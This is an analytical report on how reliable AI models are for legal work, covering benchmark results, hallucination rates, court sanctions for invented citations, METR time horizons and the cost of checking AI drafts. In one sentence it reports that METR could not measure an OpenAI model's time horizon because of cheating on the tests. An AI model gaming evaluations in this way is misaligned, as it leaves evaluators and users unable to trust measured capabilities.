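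His objection is stronger for clients and opponents than for judges. Judges publish their reasons and mostly follow earlier decisions, so a developer could compare a simulated judge with real rulings. But those rulings cover only arguments that lawyers have made. A model practising against the simulation would search for unusual arguments that the simulated judge overrates, and the developer would have no real rulings to check them against.

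Running many real cases in parallel reduces the noise but not the delay. It is most practical for small, repetitive disputes. According to the Ministry of Justice, courts in England and Wales received 191,000 money claims for under £500 in the last quarter of 2025 and held 9,600 small claims trials. A company that brings thousands of similar debt claims could randomly send each debtor one of two versions of a letter and compare how much money each version brings in, without needing a trial. It would have a reliable answer within a year. Large mergers are too few and too different from each other for this method. A lawyer also owes each client her best judgement, so she could assign arguments at random only if she didn't know which was better.

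That leaves expert opinion, the basis of the rubrics described earlier. An expert can judge a piece of work in minutes, drawing on cases that finished long ago. But experts learned from slow and noisy feedback too. A litigator who tried ten cases a year would need 320 years to try the 3,200 cases in the example, so she can't have learned from her own results whether one opening wins five percentage points more often than another. She relies on training, reasoning and what her colleagues believe, and a model can learn from all of these without waiting for a court. Slow feedback is therefore only a weak reason to think that AI can't match experienced lawyers. It is more likely to make it hard for AI to find out which of their beliefs are wrong.

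## Reliability and invented facts in high-stakes work

A model that knew everything an experienced litigator believes could still be risky to rely on, because it might apply that knowledge well in one case and badly in the next. Reliability covers several qualities that a single accuracy score doesn't separate:

- Average accuracy is the share of answers that are right across many tasks.
- Consistency is how often a model gets the same task right when it tries again.
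- Worst-case error is the damage that a model's most serious mistakes would do.
- Abstention means declining to answer. A reliable model abstains when it doesn't know.

Average accuracy and consistency can differ a lot. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether a model can find the right figures in spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A firm can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong, but it's much harder to plan around a mistake that happens once in five attempts.

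Average accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose one model makes a $100 mistake in 10% of memos, while another makes a mistake that loses the supplier's $80,000 claim in 1% of memos. The model with 90% accuracy costs its users $10 a memo on average, and the model with 99% accuracy costs them $800.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a document has to meet $n$ criteria, and a model meets each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect document is

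$$P(\text{perfect}) = p^{\,n}$$

On a legal task with 62 criteria, a model that meets 94.4% of them on average produces a perfect document only about 3% of the time. The pass rate would have to be much higher for perfect documents to be common.

| Chance of a perfect document | Criterion pass rate needed (62 criteria) |
|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 99.83% |
| 99% | 99.98% |

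Raising the criterion pass rate from 94.4% to 98.9% cuts errors to a fifth of their previous level. Progress can therefore look sudden, because a model whose pass rate rises by only a few points may go from almost never finishing a task perfectly to doing so half the time.

Real errors aren't independent. The best agent on the legal benchmark described at the start meets 94.4% of criteria and fully completes 20.8% of tasks, about seven times the rate in the first row of the table, so its errors must cluster. One mistake may break several criteria at once. For example, a model that misreads the date on the supplier's invoice will also get the wrong interest, filing deadline and time limit for the customer to report faults. Some tasks are also much harder than others, so failures are concentrated in those tasks.

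If documents meet 94.4% of criteria on average, almost any share of them could be perfect. None would be perfect if every document missed three or four criteria, but 94.4% would be if the other 5.6% failed every criterion. Lawyers would much prefer the second case, because they could spot and discard the failed documents at a glance and use the rest unchanged.

There is good evidence that failures cluster on particular tasks in software too. METR has AI models attempt each of its test tasks six times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have passed all six on only one task in 64. Trying again therefore helps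 mainly with the mixed third, and only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy when the task has tests and much harder when the task is to write a memo.

The risk of error also grows with each step of a long job. At 99% reliability per step, a 50-step job goes right about 60% of the time. A coding agent can run tests as it goes and fix a mistake before building on it. An agent that applies the wrong state's law to the supplier's contract has no test to catch the mistake, and may base everything that follows on it.

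Perfection is a harsh standard for a document, though. Many partners would accept a memo that missed one minor point out of 62 and add the point themselves.

### The price of higher reliability

METR's time horizons give a rough measure of how much ability is left when users ask for more reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which in its usual form is

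$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

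*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5. For Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the task length at a 50% success rate comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the length at 80% comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. With either model, a user who wants an 80% success rate instead of 50% is limited to tasks about a fifth as long.

These are the latest figures METR could settle on, and the longer ones are very uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June 2026, METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating on the tests. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty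 and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Lawyers would want far more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method and on faulty tasks. If mistakes in the tests made 1% of the tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

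GPT-5's two horizons imply a $k$ of about 0.81. With that value, the fitted curve gives a time horizon of about nine minutes at a 90% success rate, under four minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. The 99% figure is too uncertain to take literally because it extends the curve well beyond the point where METR trusts it.

High reliability may still arrive fairly soon after moderate reliability. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in spring 2026 was longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon about nine months earlier. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, because the trends at 50% and 80% do. If time horizons kept growing tenfold a year and the curve kept its shape, models would handle tasks at 99% reliability about two and a half years after earlier models handled the same tasks at 50%. At the older pace of threefold a year, the gap would be about five years. Gary Marcus objects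 in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the curves will continue.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are at least more reliable than estimates of the horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

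AI agents' success rates fall at much shorter task lengths in real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the company's data to estimate its agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Raising the required success rate from roughly half to 80% thus seems to shorten the tasks agents can handle even more in practice than on METR's tests.

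Part of the difference comes from measurement. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program scores all of them and that very few penalize a single mistake, as METR acknowledges. In litigation, one missed deadline can end the case. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

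### When AI help pays

People don't need perfect reliability before they use AI, because they can check its work and because they make mistakes themselves. A simple test of whether AI help pays is

$$B = w\,(T - C) - (q_{\text{AI}} - q_{\text{person}})\,L$$

Here $B$ is the net benefit, $w$ is the value of an hour of the lawyer's time, $T$ is the hours the model saves, and $C$ is the hours spent checking. The chance that a serious error gets through is $q_{\text{AI}}$ when a model drafts the work and the lawyer checks it, and $q_{\text{person}}$ when the lawyer does it alone. Such an error costs $L$.

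The example below uses invented numbers, including a value of $200 an hour for the lawyer's time. It compares two jobs in the supplier's case: a summary of old emails for the lawyer's own use, and a brief opposing the customer's attempt to have the claim dismissed.

| | Email summary | Brief, unchecked | Brief, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Hours of checking | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
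| Value of the time gained | $350 | $1,200 | $400 |
| Chance of a missed error with AI | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of an error without AI | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of an error | $300 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Extra expected cost of errors | $9 | $7,200 | $800 |
| Net benefit | +$341 | −$6,000 | −$400 |

The email summary is worth having even though the model makes more mistakes than the lawyer would. With $80,000 at stake in the brief, saving two hours by drafting it with AI is worthwhile only if this adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of a serious error. The checked brief adds too much risk, even though only one in 50 goes wrong.

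The main difference from coding is how long it takes to check the model's work. Checking code takes almost no time for everything the tests cover, while checking a brief for missing cases can use up most of the time saved. A model with the same error rate on both tasks can therefore be very useful for code but not worth using for a brief.

The comparison with people can also favour AI. If a model's drafts, once checked, went wrong less often than the lawyer's own, the last part of the formula would become a gain, largest where the stakes are highest. The lawyer could already get some of that gain by writing the brief herself and asking a model to look for mistakes. Suppose she spends 15 minutes ($50 of her time) reading its suggestions, and this cuts the chance of a serious error from 1% to 0.5%. That is worth $400 on average. High stakes can therefore justify using AI as an extra reader,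 even though they call for care with AI drafting.

Someone other than the person who saves the time often pays for the error. If a brief fails because the lawyer didn't check it, the client loses the $80,000, so a lawyer who considers only her own gains and losses will check too little.

### Four ways to get the law wrong

Hallucinations are false statements that models present as fact. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton distinguishes invented cases and citations, false quotations, and misrepresentations of what a real case stands for. Such misrepresentations usually concern the holding, the ruling on a point of law that decided the case. Omissions can do as much damage. An omission is not itself a false statement, but it becomes one if the model adds that no court has decided otherwise.

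| Error | Example in the supplier's case | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The brief cites a decision that no court ever made | Look up the citation |
| False quotation | The case is real, but the quoted sentence isn't in it | Search the text of the opinion |
| Misstated holding | The court said that 90 days was too long to wait before reporting faults, and the brief says it was acceptable | Read the opinion |
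| Omission | The brief leaves out a later decision that went the other way | Research the question again |

The errors further down the table are harder to notice and take more work to find. A judge can catch an invented case by looking it up, but if the case is real and its holding is distorted, the judge will find a genuine opinion on roughly the right subject and have to read it closely to see the problem. In a discussion of trademark and copyright cases, Mondaq (2026) warns that a model may also leave out one part of a multi-part legal test when summarising it. A busy lawyer who knows the area well may not check such a familiar rule.

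### Guessing and declining to answer

Models invent facts partly because tests reward them for guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, which gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. A model that guesses will sometimes be right, so it scores higher than one that declines to answer when unsure. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them, while its older o4-mini declined 1%.

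How willing a model should be to guess depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and declining scores zero. A model that thinks its answer has probability $p$ of being right should give it only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. An invented case in a brief might do 50 times as much harm as a genuine one does good. The model should then cite a case only when its confidence that the case exists is above 98%. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 98% confidence are right about 98% of the time.

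*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses in this way, with $\lambda = 1$. The original version has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis updated the test in October 2026, removing the questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest hallucination rates as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis also measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. These figures do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of its facts wrong. The formula is

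$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are both near the top of the ranking. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54. The other figures in the table are calculated, with some rounding.

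| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives about five times as many wrong answers. Someone collecting ideas for an argument might prefer it, because a wrong lead wastes only a few minutes. Someone filling in the citations of a finished brief would be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon. A high hallucination rate is not always bad. A model that answered 95 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a rate of 100%. Most people would still trust it more than a model that answered 40 correctly, got six wrong and declined the rest.

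The wide range among leading models suggests that developers can train away much of the guessing. The test measures what a model can recall, whereas legal AI tools usually search a database before they answer. Searching reduces invented facts but doesn't eliminate them. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading legal research tools that search first still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools used older models, so current rates are probably lower.

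### The court record

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, collects similar decisions from around the world. It had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 in June, and Mondaq reported 1,870 on August 11. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 by October 10. The database therefore grew by about five entries a day between May and October.

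Most of the people involved aren't lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill AI counted, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. But the number involving lawyers has risen quickly, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. When a US lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, had much worse consequences. In June 2025, the lawyer for Affable Avenue asked the court to dismiss the claim, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. While she was still considering the matter, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another invented case.

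The lawyer said he had found the cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but had never checked the citations himself. Repeated AI review is of little use if it never includes looking up the cases. On February 5, 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the strength of its defence. On October 9, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had exposed the false citations (National Law Review, 2026). She objected to his repeated failure to verify AI-assisted research, not to its use.

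If each of the 60 citations in a legal brief had an independent 99% chance of being genuine, the brief would have a 45% chance of containing at least one fake. To be 99% sure that all 60 were genuine, a lawyer would need a method that invents no more than about one citation in 6,000.

Other decisions involve subtler errors. In May 2026, a judge in Louisiana found that a lawyer had filed seven quotations that either weren't in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. A law clerk had caught false quotations in an earlier draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. In *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn*, decided in Connecticut on August 4, a lawyer had used three AI tools and filed four false quotations and four misstated holdings. He had to pay $3,500, and the judge referred him to the state bar.

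The database shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often AI gets the law wrong. The error rate would be the number of faulty filings divided by the number of filings written with AI, and nobody knows either number. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, so the database omits errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before filing.

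The growth in cases is just as hard to interpret. The Straits Times reports that, in Charlotin's data, hallucinations in court filings rose eightfold in a year. If filings written with AI had risen twentyfold in that time, the error rate would have fallen by more than half. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become better at looking for fakes, and the award in *Flycatcher* gives lawyers a financial reason to report them.

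These counts also can't rank tools by reliability without figures on how many filings each tool helped to write. According to The Straits Times, the data suggests that specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. ChatGPT appears most often, but it may also be the tool that most people use. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers named a tool, and that roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, for example, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool from Westlaw.

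The database is also a poor guide to which errors are most common. It probably greatly overrepresents invented cases relative to omissions, because an opponent can expose an invented case with one search, while an omission may never come to light.

### The easiest failure to fix

Of all legal AI's failures, invented cases may be the least useful for predicting its future, though they get the most attention. A legal AI tool with a complete case database can look up every citation in a draft and remove those it can't find before showing the draft to anyone. Developers can also use this lookup as a verifier in reinforcement learning. If AI improves fastest at checkable work, citing real cases should be one of the legal skills that improve fastest.

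Some of the checks already exist. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, PelAIkan, though he can't guarantee that it won't make mistakes. On the legal benchmark, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every criterion, so developers who want a high score have a reason to reduce hallucinations. The main practical obstacle to automatic checking is gaps in free databases, which matter less to a firm that pays for a commercial one.

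False quotations are almost as easy to catch. Software can search the opinion for the quoted words, allowing for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes. It needs the full text, and it can't detect whether a quotation is misleading out of context. For example, the court may have quoted an argument in order to reject it.

Misstated holdings are harder to catch, because the checker has to understand the opinion. Model judges can help, but they need to be much better than those in Verma's tests, which often accepted citations to the wrong page. Omitted cases are even harder to catch. A second model could find many of them by researching the question independently and comparing its list of cases with the brief's, but it wouldn't find cases that both models overlooked.

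Removing a false citation doesn't repair the argument it supported. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, a lawyer deleted the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that had relied on them. The judge held that this did not correct the filing. A tool that only removes citations it can't find could do the same, leaving a central claim unsupported in a brief that cites only real cases.

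Better tools could even make review less reliable for a while. Suppose 10% of a model's briefs contain a serious error, usually an invented case, and the lawyer's review catches nine out of ten. One brief in 100 then goes out with an error. Now suppose an automatic check removes the invented cases, so that only 4% of briefs contain a serious error, but these errors are distorted holdings and omissions, and the lawyer catches only half. Two briefs in 100 then go out with an error. This can happen only if the lawyer checks less carefully than before, because the automatic check removes errors and doesn't create any. But a lawyer who hasn't seen a fake citation in months may well stop reading the cases.

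## How well AI does legal work

Before 2026, most tests of legal AI used short questions with known answers. One example is LegalBench, a 2023 collection of legal reasoning tasks. Yang and colleagues explain that graders score it by comparing each answer with a label or a reference answer. Such tests are cheap to run, but a high score can be weak evidence of legal skill. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the legal software company Paxton AI advertised accuracy of over 94% on a test that asked whether one case had explicitly overruled another. The questions were so easy that a program that only counts words gets nearly all of them right.

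Sellers of legal research tools advertised that their products eliminated or avoided hallucinations because they searched legal sources before answering. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues) reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tests of several of these products. Thomson Reuters, whose tool had the 33% rate, responded that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%. Guha and colleagues point out that outsiders can't explain the difference without knowing how the company built its test.

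Practising lawyers had similar trouble. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. Although it had a small set of relevant briefs to work from, 66% of its answers had problems, such as missing a legal nuance. These results are mostly out of date because the models behind the tools have improved a great deal. Newer tests use longer tasks and stricter grading.

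### Legal research

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Vals AI test of 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. In one question, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers, and a finance company buys them and leases them to it. The trailers break down and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Can the haulage company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the faults? The answer to both is no, because in this kind of lease the customer has to keep paying even if the equipment fails.

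The model has up to three hours for each question and can search the web and CourtListener, a free case database. A model judge, GPT-5.4, then grades the answer against a rubric with 9.4 criteria on average. The answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and every source it cites is genuine. On the trailer question, Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but failed because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, met every criterion but failed because it cited no authority.

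Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 13 models in the paper. It earned 85.4% of the available marks but got only 42.9% of the questions fully right, and that fell to 8.7% without the search tools. It therefore relied heavily on finding and reading the law, as lawyers do, so it matters less that a model can't memorise every statute and case.

Searching more did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question but got only 15.5% of questions fully right, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls.

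Across all 13 models, 41% of failures involved a criterion with the highest weight, usually the central legal conclusion. Many of the others were omissions of a specific statute or controlling case. In a further 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because of a bad citation.

Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling conflicting authorities, such as decisions from different states. The models' average all-pass rate was 20.4% on these questions and 29.9% on the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the length of the rubric and the number of sources. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average. Results also varied by field of law, with average rates of 44.2% in health law and 14.9% in family law.

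Scores have risen quickly since then. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) ranks models on 208 of the questions, which the company keeps private. On November 5, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%.

### Assignments from a partner

Much of a junior lawyer's work is preparing documents rather than answering legal research questions. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks of this kind in 24 practice areas. Each task has a short instruction, like one a partner might give an associate, and a folder of documents. The model has to work out which documents matter and produce something a partner could review.

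In one task, a client plans to buy a fictional software company for $458 million. The model has to find the contracts that the sale would affect and write a memo for the deal team and the board on the risks. Harvey's staff planted nine legal issues in the documents, and the rubric has 57 criteria covering the facts, the seriousness of each risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. To meet one criterion, the memo must state that an exclusive licence will stop being exclusive after the sale.

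A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price of the deal.

Three organisations have published results using Harvey's tasks. Harvey published its own in May, in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that 13 of the 28 models tested completed no tasks. Artificial Analysis has since replaced that version with a stricter one, in which a material hallucination voids the whole task. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) covers a separate set of runs.

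| Version | Leading model | Tasks completed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis v1.0, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Artificial Analysis v1.1, late 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |
| Vals AI v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the versions differ in their judges, software and scoring rules. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both warn against comparing them. Astra for Law is a legal version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

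Harvey wrote the tasks and criteria, and it has a commercial interest in the results because it sells legal AI. It concluded from the May scores that no single model was enough for legal work and that the best products would combine several. That may well be right, since different models led in different practice areas, but it also favors the kind of product Harvey sells.

In the May results, agents that checked a draft and then revised it completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, which is a lot when the leader completes only 7.1%. This doesn't prove that revising caused the difference, because better models may revise more often.

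### When better models score lower

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how it ranks on legal tests. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, but it completed only 7.2% of Harvey's tasks in Artificial Analysis' version and 5.0% in Vals AI's version. Some newer models also score lower on Legal Research Bench than the ones they replaced.

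Some of these differences are probably luck. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions fully right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score near 50% on 208 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about seven points either way. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the next three models by one question, 116 to 115. Claude Opus 5.5 got ten fewer questions right than the older Claude Opus 5, which could also be due to chance. When Drozdov and colleagues compared each of their 13 models with the one ranked just below it, only two of the 12 differences were statistically significant.

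OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 100 of the 208 questions fully right, while the newer GPT-6 Sol got only 60, a gap too large to be explained by luck alone. GPT-6 Sol processed less than half as many tokens per question, so it may have stopped too soon. But Claude Opus 5.5 processed three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5 and scored no better.

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI rank models differently on Harvey's tasks, and hallucinations seem to account for much of the difference. Artificial Analysis' current version penalises them directly, while Vals AI's doesn't.

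| Model | Material hallucinations per task | Artificial Analysis score | Vals AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 0.62 | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 0.89 | 10.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.75 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra rarely hallucinates on these tasks and scores nearly the same in both versions. Four of the other five models complete 9 to 14 percentage points more tasks in Vals AI's version. The two versions also use different software and judges, so the hallucination rule may not be the only reason for the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 is an exception, since it hallucinates often and does badly in both versions.

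The model that meets the most criteria isn't always the one that makes the fewest false statements. On the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria, more than Astra for Law, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and completed only 8.9% of the tasks. A firm that wants research notes for a lawyer to check might therefore choose a different model from a firm that wants documents with few false statements.

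### What all-pass grading proves

An all-pass rate depends heavily on how many criteria the rubric has, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. Harvey's public tasks average about 60 criteria and Vals AI's research questions average 9.4, so the lower scores on Harvey's tasks don't prove that drafting is harder for AI than research. Within Legal Research Bench, the average all-pass rate fell from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% on those with 13 or more.

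Software tests are strict too, since a coding model fails if its program fails any required test. But one correct change can make a program pass many tests at once. A legal memo has to cover each issue separately, and the writer may not know which details the rubric requires.

Mistakes in the rubric also matter more under this system. Harvey removed 17 criteria from its 120 private tasks because nobody could satisfy them. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass before the change.

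The model judge also makes mistakes. For Legal Research Bench, three attorneys and the judge marked the same 341 criteria, and the judge wrongly failed about one in ten of those that most of the attorneys considered met. If those mistakes were independent, a flawless answer with nine criteria would pass only about 38% of the time. They evidently cluster, because the judge agreed in 86.7% of cases with the majority of attorneys on whether the whole answer passed.

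Any two attorneys gave the same mark on 83.4% of criteria, while the judge agreed with the majority of attorneys on 87.4%. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the judge did better than the human baseline, but the two figures aren't comparable, because only the judge was compared with the majority. For pairs of attorneys to agree 83.4% of the time, all three must have agreed on about 75% of criteria and split two to one on the rest. Each attorney therefore agreed with the majority on about 92% of criteria, more often than the judge did. This comparison slightly favors the attorneys, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority.

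Neither Vals AI nor Harvey has published a human score on the same rubrics, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The attorneys who wrote the questions for Legal Research Bench also wrote reference answers, but those pass by definition. Nobody knows how often another experienced attorney, given the same three hours, would include everything the rubric requires. A model at 55.8% is far behind if that figure is 95%, but already ahead if it is 50%.

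Before a court enters a default judgment, it must check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had entered default judgments. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and reduced the amount in 10%, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have corrected before judgment. Depending on how much these groups overlap, the court handled between 54% and 68% of the cases without a mistake, even though its checklist had only seven requirements.

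The court's attorneys had about four minutes per case, so the audit is not a fair human baseline for research questions. It also covered only cases in which the court granted judgment, which left out any that the court had correctly refused. But it does show that ordinary legal work often fails an all-pass standard.

Many lawyers don't insist on perfection from AI. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that only 6% of survey respondents required 100% accuracy before they would use AI tools, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%. More respondents wanted output that was easier to verify (35%) than wanted higher accuracy (21%). An all-pass rate is a reasonable measure of how often a lawyer could use a document without adding anything, but it reveals little about how useful the other documents are or whether a person would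 have done better.

### AI against lawyers

AI has usually done well in direct comparisons with people. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared lawyers from a US firm with four AI products on 200 legal research questions, which they answered in July 2025. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%.

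The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On 150 of the 200 questions, the AI products had a higher average score than the lawyers. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the three specialised legal products, but the specialised products cited better sources.

Vals AI also reports that AI won by an average of 31 percentage points where it did better and lost by an average of nine where the lawyers did better. These margins don't fit the overall scores, because averaged over all the questions they would give AI a lead of about 21 points, but its actual lead was between five and nine.

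The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the work needed more context or judgement. Questions involving several jurisdictions were harder for both the lawyers and most of the AI products. Models also struggle with conflicting authorities on Legal Research Bench, but there is no human score for those questions, so it is unclear whether the difficulty reflects a particular weakness of AI or the questions are hard for lawyers too.

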